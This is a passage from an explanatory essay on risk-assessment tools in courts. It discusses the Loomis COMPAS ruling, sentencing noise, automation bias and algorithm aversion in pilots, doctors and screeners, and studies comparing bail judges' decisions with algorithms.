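The court still restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may use a score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison and to set the conditions of supervision. They may also use it to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, but not as the deciding factor. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on the score. The court called risk assessment a "poor fit" for deciding a sentence's length, since sentencing has aims other than preventing reoffending.

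Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores;
- scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet checked the tool on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
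- its developers intended it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The restrictions are hard to apply. A judge who sends a low-risk offender to a programme instead of prison, or refuses a high-risk offender the same programme, is deciding whether to imprison him. The warning about groups is also less helpful than it sounds, because if 24% of people with the thief's score reoffend, 24% is a reasonable estimate for him until the judge learns more.

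Loomis lost largely because the sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. A judge may sincerely believe this and be wrong. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes the law professor Danielle Citron, who warned that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* argues that when an algorithm is secret, due process should not depend on whether its score was "determinative".

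Two justices agreed with the result but had reservations. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, and complained that the court did not understand how COMPAS worked. The court had refused a brief from the company that might have explained it.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017. In December 2018, Iowa's highest court had three chances to address the due process question, but found that the defendants had not properly raised it at sentencing, according to the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018). The Iowa Court of Appeals (2021) declined to consider another due process complaint for the same reason, and held that state law allows judges to consider risk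 tools as "pertinent information". In a later Iowa case, Demetrias Martin argued that the state's tool had not been "validated", as a sentencing statute required. He lost, according to Midpage's legal database entry *State of Iowa v. Demetrias*. None of these Iowa rulings decides whether due process limits the use of a risk score.

### The case against leaving it to the judge

The Wisconsin ruling leaves each judge to decide how much a score should count. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, thought judges had far too much freedom of this kind. In *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973), he described their sentencing powers as almost wholly unchecked. He gave the example of two men with no criminal record who had cashed forged cheques. One received 15 years in prison for a cheque of $58.40, and the other received 30 days for a cheque of $35.20. Frankel wanted a commission to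 write sentencing rules. He also wanted judges to have a checklist, with numerical grades where possible, and even computers to help them think in an orderly way.

Real cases always differ somewhat, so researchers gave judges identical ones. In a 1974 study, 50 federal judges read the same case files. Their sentences for one heroin dealer ranged from one year to ten, and for one bank robber from five years to eighteen. In a 1981 survey, 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case, according to *Noise* (2021) by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Private information cannot explain these differences, because every judge had the same facts.

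Kahneman and colleagues divide this variation into two main parts. Level noise is the difference between generally harsh and generally lenient judges. Pattern noise is the remaining disagreement over which cases deserve longer sentences, as when one judge is unusually hard on thieves and another on fraudsters. In the 1981 survey, each had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 2.4 years. Their squares add, so the total was √(2.4² + 2.4²), or about 3.4 years. Disagreement about the aims of punishment would produce pattern noise. The car thief, who can't choose his judge, may get extra time from one who thinks his youth makes him risky or less from one who thinks it makes him less to blame.

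Congress largely adopted Frankel's idea of a commission in 1984. The federal guidelines, which took effect in 1987, used a table with 43 levels of offence seriousness and six categories of criminal history to set a narrow range of months. Judges had to stay within the range in most cases. The researchers James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith compared judges who were randomly assigned cases in the same courts. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17% before the guidelines and by about 11% in the first years afterwards.

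The greater consistency had drawbacks. For many years, the guidelines stated that a defendant's age, including youth, was not ordinarily relevant to whether a judge should sentence outside the recommended range. Critics also argued that the guidelines shifted power to prosecutors, whose choice of charges now had more influence on the sentence. The *Woodson* justices had noticed a similar shift under mandatory death sentences. Juries that thought death too harsh refused to convict, and no court could review that use of discretion.

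In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. A jury's verdict had supported a sentence of just under 22 years for Freddie Booker, a drug dealer, but the judge found further facts and imposed 30. The court held that mandatory guidelines could not raise a sentence based on facts that no jury had found. It based this on the right to a jury and did not rule that sentences must be individual. The economist and law professor Crystal Yang later found that differences between judges roughly doubled after the ruling. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences 2.8 months longer than an average judge did. Afterwards, the gap was 5.9 months.

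Noise is easier to measure than other errors in sentencing because you can measure it without knowing the right sentence. If one judge gives an offender three years and another would give the same offender nine, at least one is wrong. But judges who agree can still be wrong. Suppose the just sentence for a crime is four years. Three judges who all impose eight years are consistent, but each is further from the just sentence than any of three judges who impose two, four and six.

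A formula can guarantee that two people with the same recorded facts get the same score, and clear guidelines can make their sentences more alike. Defendants can then better predict their punishment, and appeal courts can more easily spot an unusually harsh or lenient sentence. But somebody must first decide which differences between people should count. North Carolina's law, though consistent as written, prescribed the same sentence for the man who fired the gun and the man in the car.

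## When do people rely too much on a machine, and when too little?

Risk scores can make decisions more consistent only if people follow them, but people who follow a score also copy its mistakes. The same person can rely on a machine too much in one case and too little in another. They rely too much when they accept advice that other available facts show to be wrong, and too little when they reject good advice without a good enough reason.

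Most research on over-reliance concerns automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term broadly for any tendency to over-rely on an automated system. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses it more narrowly for letting the machine's output replace a careful search for information. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a hotline screener sends an investigator because of a high score based on another family's records. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a screener overlooks an alarming detail in the teacher's account because no "High Risk" notice appeared.

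Following a tool's wrong advice is automation bias if the judge had, or could easily have found, information that exposed the error. Without such information, trusting the tool can be justified. Suppose a tool is right in 90% of cases and a judge knows nothing relevant that the tool leaves out. A judge who always follows it will be wrong in 10% of cases but has no way to do better.

Automation bias also differs from complacency, which means monitoring a machine less than the job requires. An operator who rarely checks the gauges is complacent even when nothing goes wrong, whereas automation bias shows up in the decisions people make. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

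### The flight-simulator experiments

The standard laboratory evidence comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the design and results in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. These students knew that the aid could fail and the gauges and map were always accurate.

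Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the mistake. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

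Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. According to the 1999 paper's abstract, people without the aid did better, but in the NASA figures they did better only on the events where the aid failed. The aid reduced total errors but added some that unaided students almost never made.

The students considerably underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed about 81% on average. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but the group as a whole still followed most of its wrong instructions. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes is therefore not enough to make people check it.

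### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort and usually changes nothing. A student who checked all 94 of the aid's instructions would have found 88 of them correct. Skipping some checks is a sensible way to save time, especially when errors do little harm, but it is harder to defend when an error leaves a child in danger.

Divided attention makes this worse. The students had to keep steering while they watched the gauges, and people can take the silence of an aid that announces events as a sign that there is nothing to look at. Eye-tracking in breast-cancer screening shows the same effect in radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the share of cancers that a typical reader caught fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also looked at these cases less.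 At least some apparently missed the cancer because they did not search for it, rather than because they saw it and deferred to the machine.

Another explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants diagnosed skin conditions. Some saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis, and others saw it afterwards. When the AI was wrong, both doctors and members of the public did worse if they had seen its suggestion first.

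But a person who decides first can have the opposite problem. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which an AI repeated a pathologist's mistaken estimate of how much of a sample was tumour. The agreement reinforced the mistake, which the researchers call "false confirmation". Surprisingly, time pressure weakened the effect.

A machine may also seem to have authority. Petrov's orders were to rely on the computer. Even without such orders, people may feel that a computer's answer is the official one and that they need a special reason to disagree.

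A related explanation is that people feel less responsible when a machine has already given an answer. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, cite earlier work that calls this a "moral buffer" between a decision and its consequences. In the flight simulator, students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than why they did it.

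In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. The pairs missed about as many events and followed about as many wrong instructions as the students who flew alone. This may be because each person in a pair can assume the other is watching. Skitka cites earlier research that found people often make less effort in a group.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Unlike students in a simulator, the people tested in medical experiments have expertise that could help protect them from a machine's mistakes, and the researchers know the right diagnosis. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each scan. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists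 a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled scans. The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so the gap reflects both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the percentages directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated.

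Other studies did measure how people perform without advice, and found that bad advice can leave professionals less accurate than no advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes one in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, below their unaided level. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations also pushed accuracy well below the baseline.

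Language models give a fluent argument along with their answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with good advice, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each case they affected. About 70% of the doctors chose to look at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians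 Wrong*.

A trial published in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. All of them received wrong recommendations in three of the six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The doctors evidently made better use of the same advice when they could see which recommendations to doubt.

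These results fit what Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 from earlier research, mostly on aviation and process control. They found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. Practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Training can still reduce automation bias. When Skitka explained to students beforehand that people tend to follow wrong instructions and miss events, they followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce the number of events they missed, and merely telling students that they must verify every instruction had no clear effect on either error.

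The skin-diagnosis experiment by Xu and colleagues looks like an exception. Among 623 members of the public distinguishing melanoma from harmless moles, language-model explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The AI was right in ten of every 12 cases, so accuracy rose on average by (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1)/12, or 7.7 points. With the same two effects, an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time would have lowered accuracy overall. The 153 primary care doctors in the study did not lose accuracy when the AI was wrong, which Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* attributes to clinical experience. But the doctors had a much harder task, in which they could name any of hundreds of skin diseases. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that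 wrong advice could change.

All these experiments used images or written cases, and several contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate in a real tool. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those who did not. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show how they would have responded to a serious error.

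### Ignoring good advice

People also reject machines that are better than they are. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants choose whether an algorithm or a person would make forecasts that their pay depended on. Participants who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The algorithm's mistakes seem to have put them off more than a person's did. This reaction is unreasonable if the person makes more mistakes, but a judge who remembers one defendant whom a tool wrongly rated as low risk might easily share it.

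Green and Chen measured how much weight people give to a risk score. They recruited 554 people online, without selecting for legal expertise, and gave each one descriptions of 25 real defendants whom courts had released before trial. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and earned more money for accurate estimates. Some also saw a score from a statistical model with an AUC of 0.67, similar to that of the tools courts use.

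Green and Chen measured the score's influence as (t − c)/(r − c), where t is the average estimate of people who saw the score, c is the average estimate of people who didn't, and r is the score. A value of 0 would mean that people ignored the score, and 1 that they adopted it. Suppose people without the score put a defendant's risk at 50%, the score is 30%, and people who see it say 38%. The influence is then (38 − 50)/(30 − 50), or 0.6. The average influence in the study was 0.61.

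| | Average accuracy reward (maximum 1) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score improved people's estimates, but they would have done better by copying it. Only 24% of those who saw the score were more accurate than it was. More confident participants did worse, and participants' ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their 25 defendants.

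In this experiment, an influence of 0.61 was too low. The participants had almost no information that the model lacked, apart from the defendant's race and sex, so they had little basis for improving on its predictions. A judge who has heard the lawyers and met the defendant has information that a model lacks, and might be right to give a score the same weight or less. The right amount of reliance therefore depends on what else the person knows.

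### Following advice selectively

People can also rely on advice more for some groups than for others, and an average can hide this. In Green and Chen's experiment, when the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. There was no such difference when the score was lower. People also went above the score in 30% of their estimates for black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

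The second pattern came from the defendants' histories, not directly from their race. The participants tended to go above the score when a defendant had a longer criminal record or had missed court before, and the black defendants had longer records and more missed court dates on average. The score already included these facts, so the participants were counting them twice. A judge could do the same without intending to treat defendants differently.

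*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments that tested for automation bias and for "selective adherence", which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. People were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence.

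The researchers ran that third experiment shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' discriminatory use of an algorithm to check childcare benefits. They suspect the scandal had made officials more careful, which is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. Their test of automation bias also differs from the medical ones. It shows that people deferred no more to the algorithm than to a human expert, but they might have followed both too readily.

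### Why agreement does not prove bias

How often people agree with a machine is a poor measure of overreliance, since a high rate may simply mean that the machine is good. Even agreement with wrong advice is weak evidence of overreliance, because some cases mislead both people and machines.

A better test uses cases with known answers and compares the decisions of people who receive advice with those of similar people who don't, looking separately at cases where the advice is right and where it is wrong. Suppose two groups of screeners each judge the same 100 hotline reports. A tool recommends investigating or dismissing each report and is right about 80 of them, but only one group sees its recommendations.

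| | Correct without advice | Correct with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right (80 reports) | 60 | 72 |
| Tool wrong (20 reports) | 8 | 4 |

The screeners with advice agreed with the tool in 88 cases, including 16 of the 20 in which it was wrong. This 80% rate of agreement with wrong advice overstates the harm, because the screeners without advice made the same mistake as the tool in 12 of those 20 cases. The advice therefore added only four errors. It also prevented 12, and total accuracy rose from 68% to 76%. If the screeners without advice had been right in only four of the 20 cases, the wrong advice would have added no errors, even with the same rate of agreement.

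The table also shows that screeners sometimes relied too little on the tool. Those with advice rejected eight correct recommendations, and would have been right in 80 cases if they had followed every recommendation. Telling them to trust the tool less might recover some of the four lost decisions, but could easily lead to more wrong decisions in other cases. They need to get better at telling which recommendations are wrong.

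Real figures can differ just as much. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 93 of those (78%) the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. But in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so only 12 went from right to wrong.

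*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both too much and too little reliance in 46 doctors who work with skin conditions. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was wrong and the model right, the doctor took the advice in 110 of 171 cases. When the doctor was right and the model wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 31 of 48. Both rates are about 64%, but because the model was usually right, too little reliance left 61 errors uncorrected, while too much created 17. No group reconsidered without advice, so some of the changes may be second thoughts the doctors would have had anyway.

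### When overreliance is most likely

Lack of knowledge is the most consistent predictor of relying too much on a machine. In Dratsch's study, the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who deferred most to the AI in the skin-diagnosis study were those who did worst without it. But these people also have the most to gain from good advice.

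People also defer more when an answer is hard to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A judge can recalculate a PSA score in a minute, but a screener cannot reread hundreds of records while calls are waiting.

Wrong advice can do more harm when it comes with apparent evidence. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors whether the sources shown with each answer supported it. When the model was wrong and a doctor saw no support, the doctor kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, the doctor kept a correct answer in only eight of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random. But the result fits the skin-diagnosis study, in which wrong advice lowered the scores of members of the public by 21.1 points with a language model's explanation and by 14.6 with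 only a prediction and a confidence level. People may treat a citation or an explanation as proof that somebody has already checked the answer.

Greater accuracy can make a machine's remaining errors more dangerous. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice in medical consultations, points out that people are more likely to miss errors when the answers are usually right. Someone who finds only one mistake a year may stop looking. The danger is greater for people who have other work at the same time and rarely learn how their cases ended.

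Hotline screeners meet several of these conditions, but staff in Allegheny County still often overrode their tool's default, so the conditions do not always make people defer to a tool. Judges usually have more help finding a tool's mistakes, because a prosecutor and a defence lawyer can each point out what a score omits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override risk tools, but there is little evidence so far on when this improves their decisions.

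## When judges overrule a risk score, are they usually right?

A judge who overrides a recommendation may agree with the score but accept more or less risk than the people who set the tool's thresholds, or may think the score is wrong about this defendant. The judge claims to predict better than the tool only in the second case. Researchers can test that claim against what defendants went on to do, although selective labels make this hard.

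### Laypeople against COMPAS

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published an experiment in which people recruited online predicted reoffending about as accurately as the risk tool COMPAS. Each of the 400 participants read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after every guess whether it was right. Their majority vote was correct for 67% of defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS. *Psychological AI* cites this research for its claim that COMPAS cannot predict more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience.

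That conclusion is too broad. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly identical results. But algorithms outperformed people in the three other datasets they examined, and the gap was particularly large when participants were not told after each guess whether they were right.

Feedback probably helped by teaching participants the base rate. Suppose police rearrest 100 of 1,000 defendants, and a participant who doesn't know how rare this is predicts it for 500. Even if those 500 include all 100 who are rearrested, the participant is wrong about the other 400. Someone who learns the outcome after each prediction soon starts to predict fewer arrests.

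Bail judges don't get this kind of feedback. A defendant may miss a hearing or be arrested again months later, often before a different judge, and nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The version of the experiment without feedback is therefore closer to the conditions judges work in.

Lin and colleagues also found that algorithms did better than people when both had a richer set of risk factors, so more information does not necessarily give people the advantage. But the participants were laypeople, and an experienced judge might use the same information better.

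### Strict and lenient judges in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm trained on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. The algorithm used only information the judge had at the hearing. The main obstacle, known as the selective labels problem, was that the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, and there was no record of what those people would have done if released.

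Their solution relies on the way courts allocate cases. Which judge a defendant gets depends mostly on who is working that shift, so strict and lenient judges in the same court see similar groups of people. Economists call this quasi-random assignment, because nobody draws lots but the effect is much the same. The comparison works as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Lenient judges see 1,000 defendants and release 900, of whom 135 miss court.
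2. Stricter judges see 1,000 similar defendants and release 800, of whom 112 miss court.
3. The researchers go back to the 900 people whom the lenient judges released, and simulate jailing the 100 with the highest predicted risk. If 45 of those 100 missed court, 90 of the remaining 800 did.

The stricter judges and the simulated rule each jail 200 people in 1,000, which is 100 more than the lenient judges jail. The stricter judges' extra detentions reduce the number who miss court by 23, and the rule's reduce it by 45. The researchers don't have to guess what the people jailed by the rule would have done, because the lenient judges released the other 900. The method can therefore test an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judges did, but not one that releases people they jailed.

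To estimate the effect on the whole city, the researchers had to infer outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. The published version of the study estimates that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, the only risk that New York judges could legally consider. The simulation behind these figures assumes that courts would follow the algorithm in every case.

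The judges did especially badly with the riskiest defendants. They released nearly half of the people whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court. In a later discussion of the study, Cass Sunstein attributes many of the errors to judges giving too much weight to the current charge. They treated high-risk people as safe if the charge was minor, and low-risk people as dangerous if it was serious.

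The judges may have had private information the algorithm lacked, but on balance it doesn't seem to have helped them. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, and releasing people according to this model led to better results than the judges' actual decisions. The model reproduced the judges' habits but not their departures from them. If most of those departures had rested on good private information, the model should have done worse than the judges.

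Judges differ in how much risk they accept, so an algorithm's better average does not prove that any particular judge is making mistakes. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test that allows for this. Suppose 40% of the people a judge releases with one kind of record miss court. The judge also jails some people with another kind of record, and the decisions of more lenient judges show that at most 20% of these would have missed court. A judge with a consistent limit on acceptable risk should release people below it and jail people above it, so the jailed group should be riskier, whatever private information the judge used. Since the jailed group is safer in this example, the judge must be predicting badly, unless the judge thinks a missed hearing matters more in that group.

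Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes of this kind when predicting failure to appear. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports at least 32%, from an earlier draft that analysed 758,027 decisions. Both figures are minimums because the test detects only judges whose decisions cannot be explained by any consistent limit. A judge who passes it may still predict worse than an algorithm.

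### Judges who had a score in front of them

These New York judges had not seen the predictions that researchers compared with their decisions. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had seen risk predictions, in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk tool. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

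The city's tool adds up points, much as the PSA does, and converts them to scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear and for a new arrest. It recommends detention if the new-arrest score is 6, as it was in about 16% of cases. The recommendation affected judges' decisions. They were nearly 14 percentage points less likely to release a defendant just above that threshold than one just below it. But they still released 54% of the people the tool recommended detaining, and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing.

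Most of the people whom judges released against the tool's advice neither missed court nor were arrested again, so in that sense most of the lenient overrides turned out well. But the study's figures imply that about 29% did one or the other, compared with about 14% of those released on the tool's advice. Judges could perhaps have released just as many people, with fewer missed court dates and arrests, by choosing different ones. The 12% whom judges jailed against the tool's advice are harder to assess, because nobody knows what they would have done if released.

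Counting good outcomes would also make strict judges look skilled. If a judge releases only the safest tenth of defendants, few of them will get into trouble, whether or not the judge is good at predicting who will. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

They call a missed court date or a new arrest misconduct. M(j) is the misconduct rate among the people whom judge j released. Mₛ(j) is the rate there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is the difference:

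ΔM(j) = M(j) − Mₛ(j)

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5%. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have committed misconduct when released, the algorithm's rate is 13.75%, and the difference, ΔM(j), is 3.75 percentage points. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but wanted to release more people than its designers did would override many recommendations and still have a ΔM(j) of zero.

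M(j) can be observed directly, but Mₛ(j) has to be estimated because judges jailed some of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants. The researchers again relied on quasi-random assignment. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate what the misconduct rate would be if everyone in the group had been released. The estimate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those whom the tool recommended releasing. They repeated this at other scores to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

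The method builds on *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2020), in which Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used it to estimate average risk separately for white and Black defendants in New York City. With those averages, they found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates remained between defendants of equal risk.

### Nine judges in ten did worse

Angelova and colleagues estimate that, at the same release rate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Those figures appear in the latest version of the paper, which the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025. In both the December 2022 and 2023 drafts, they estimate that the judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

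The researchers also report that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. This estimate is much less certain than the 90% figure. Its standard error is 14 points, compared with 6, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

The researchers also estimate that releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to 14.7%. The number of people who committed misconduct would probably still have risen, from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because judges had released only 83% of defendants. A fairer comparison keeps the number of releases the same, and there the researchers estimate that following the algorithm would have prevented about 300 offences a year, counting missed court dates.

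The differences between judges were not just luck, because judges who did worse in the first half of their cases also tended to do worse in the second. Among the 54 judges with enough cases to compare, a judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point further above the algorithm's in the first half was, on average, 0.69 points further above it in the second.

### What the better judges did differently

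The better judges did not override the tool less often than the others, and they did not differ noticeably in experience, sex, race, political affiliation or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but the researchers tested many traits, so one difference of this size could be due to chance.

Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into a "low-skill" group and a "high-skill" group, which generously included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Even so, misconduct in the high-skill group was 1.5 points lower than under the algorithm, while in the low-skill group it was 3.5 points higher.

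High-skill and low-skill judges used the tool's inputs in much the same way. When the researchers built models that predicted each group's decisions from those inputs, the two models led to almost identical misconduct rates, slightly worse than the algorithm's. But the high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so something outside the recorded inputs was helping the first group and misleading the second. Outcomes over thousands of cases can separate good private information from noise.

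Some of the information was in the pretrial report that the judges read. The low-skill judges were harsher on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more lenient than the high-skill judges towards people who were charged with violence against an adult, or whose pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to a victim, although these facts did predict misconduct.

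Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey, in which the high-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, and less to demographics such as race. The survey is small, but the answers fit the judges' decisions. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision, drug and alcohol conditions or no contact with a victim, while low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail. The researchers count defendants who could not pay their bail as jailed, so a judge who overestimated what a low-risk defendant could afford might jail them unintentionally.

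Part of the 10%'s advantage may therefore be skill in choosing conditions rather than in predicting. If drug treatment keeps someone out of trouble, a judge who orders it lowers M(j) without predicting more accurately. That skill would still be a contribution from the judge, and the tool's score could not replace it.

It is also unclear what the better judges noticed. They usually decided based on the report before the hearing, which was by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. They rarely questioned the defendant, and the prosecutor was almost never present. Yet the items the researchers coded from the reports explain very little of the better judges' advantage. These judges may have used details nobody coded, or combined the facts in ways the models didn't capture.

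The clearest example of noise was some judges' reaction to unrelated cases. After low-skill judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for murder or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rates fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Such a case is almost no evidence about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the person. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) charts the fall, which reaches about 12 points in the second shift. High-skill judges' release rates hardly changed, although the estimates are imprecise enough that chance may account for some of the difference between the groups.

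Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people they released stayed about the same, though the extra caution should have lowered it if the judges had learned something useful about risk. The car thief might have gone to jail because of someone else's crime if he had come to court in one of those weeks.

### Were the judges pursuing other aims?

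Judges who seem to predict badly may have other goals. This objection is weaker here than it would be for sentencing, because the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. But judges may care about some kinds of misconduct more than others, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests, and only arrests for violence, and got similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

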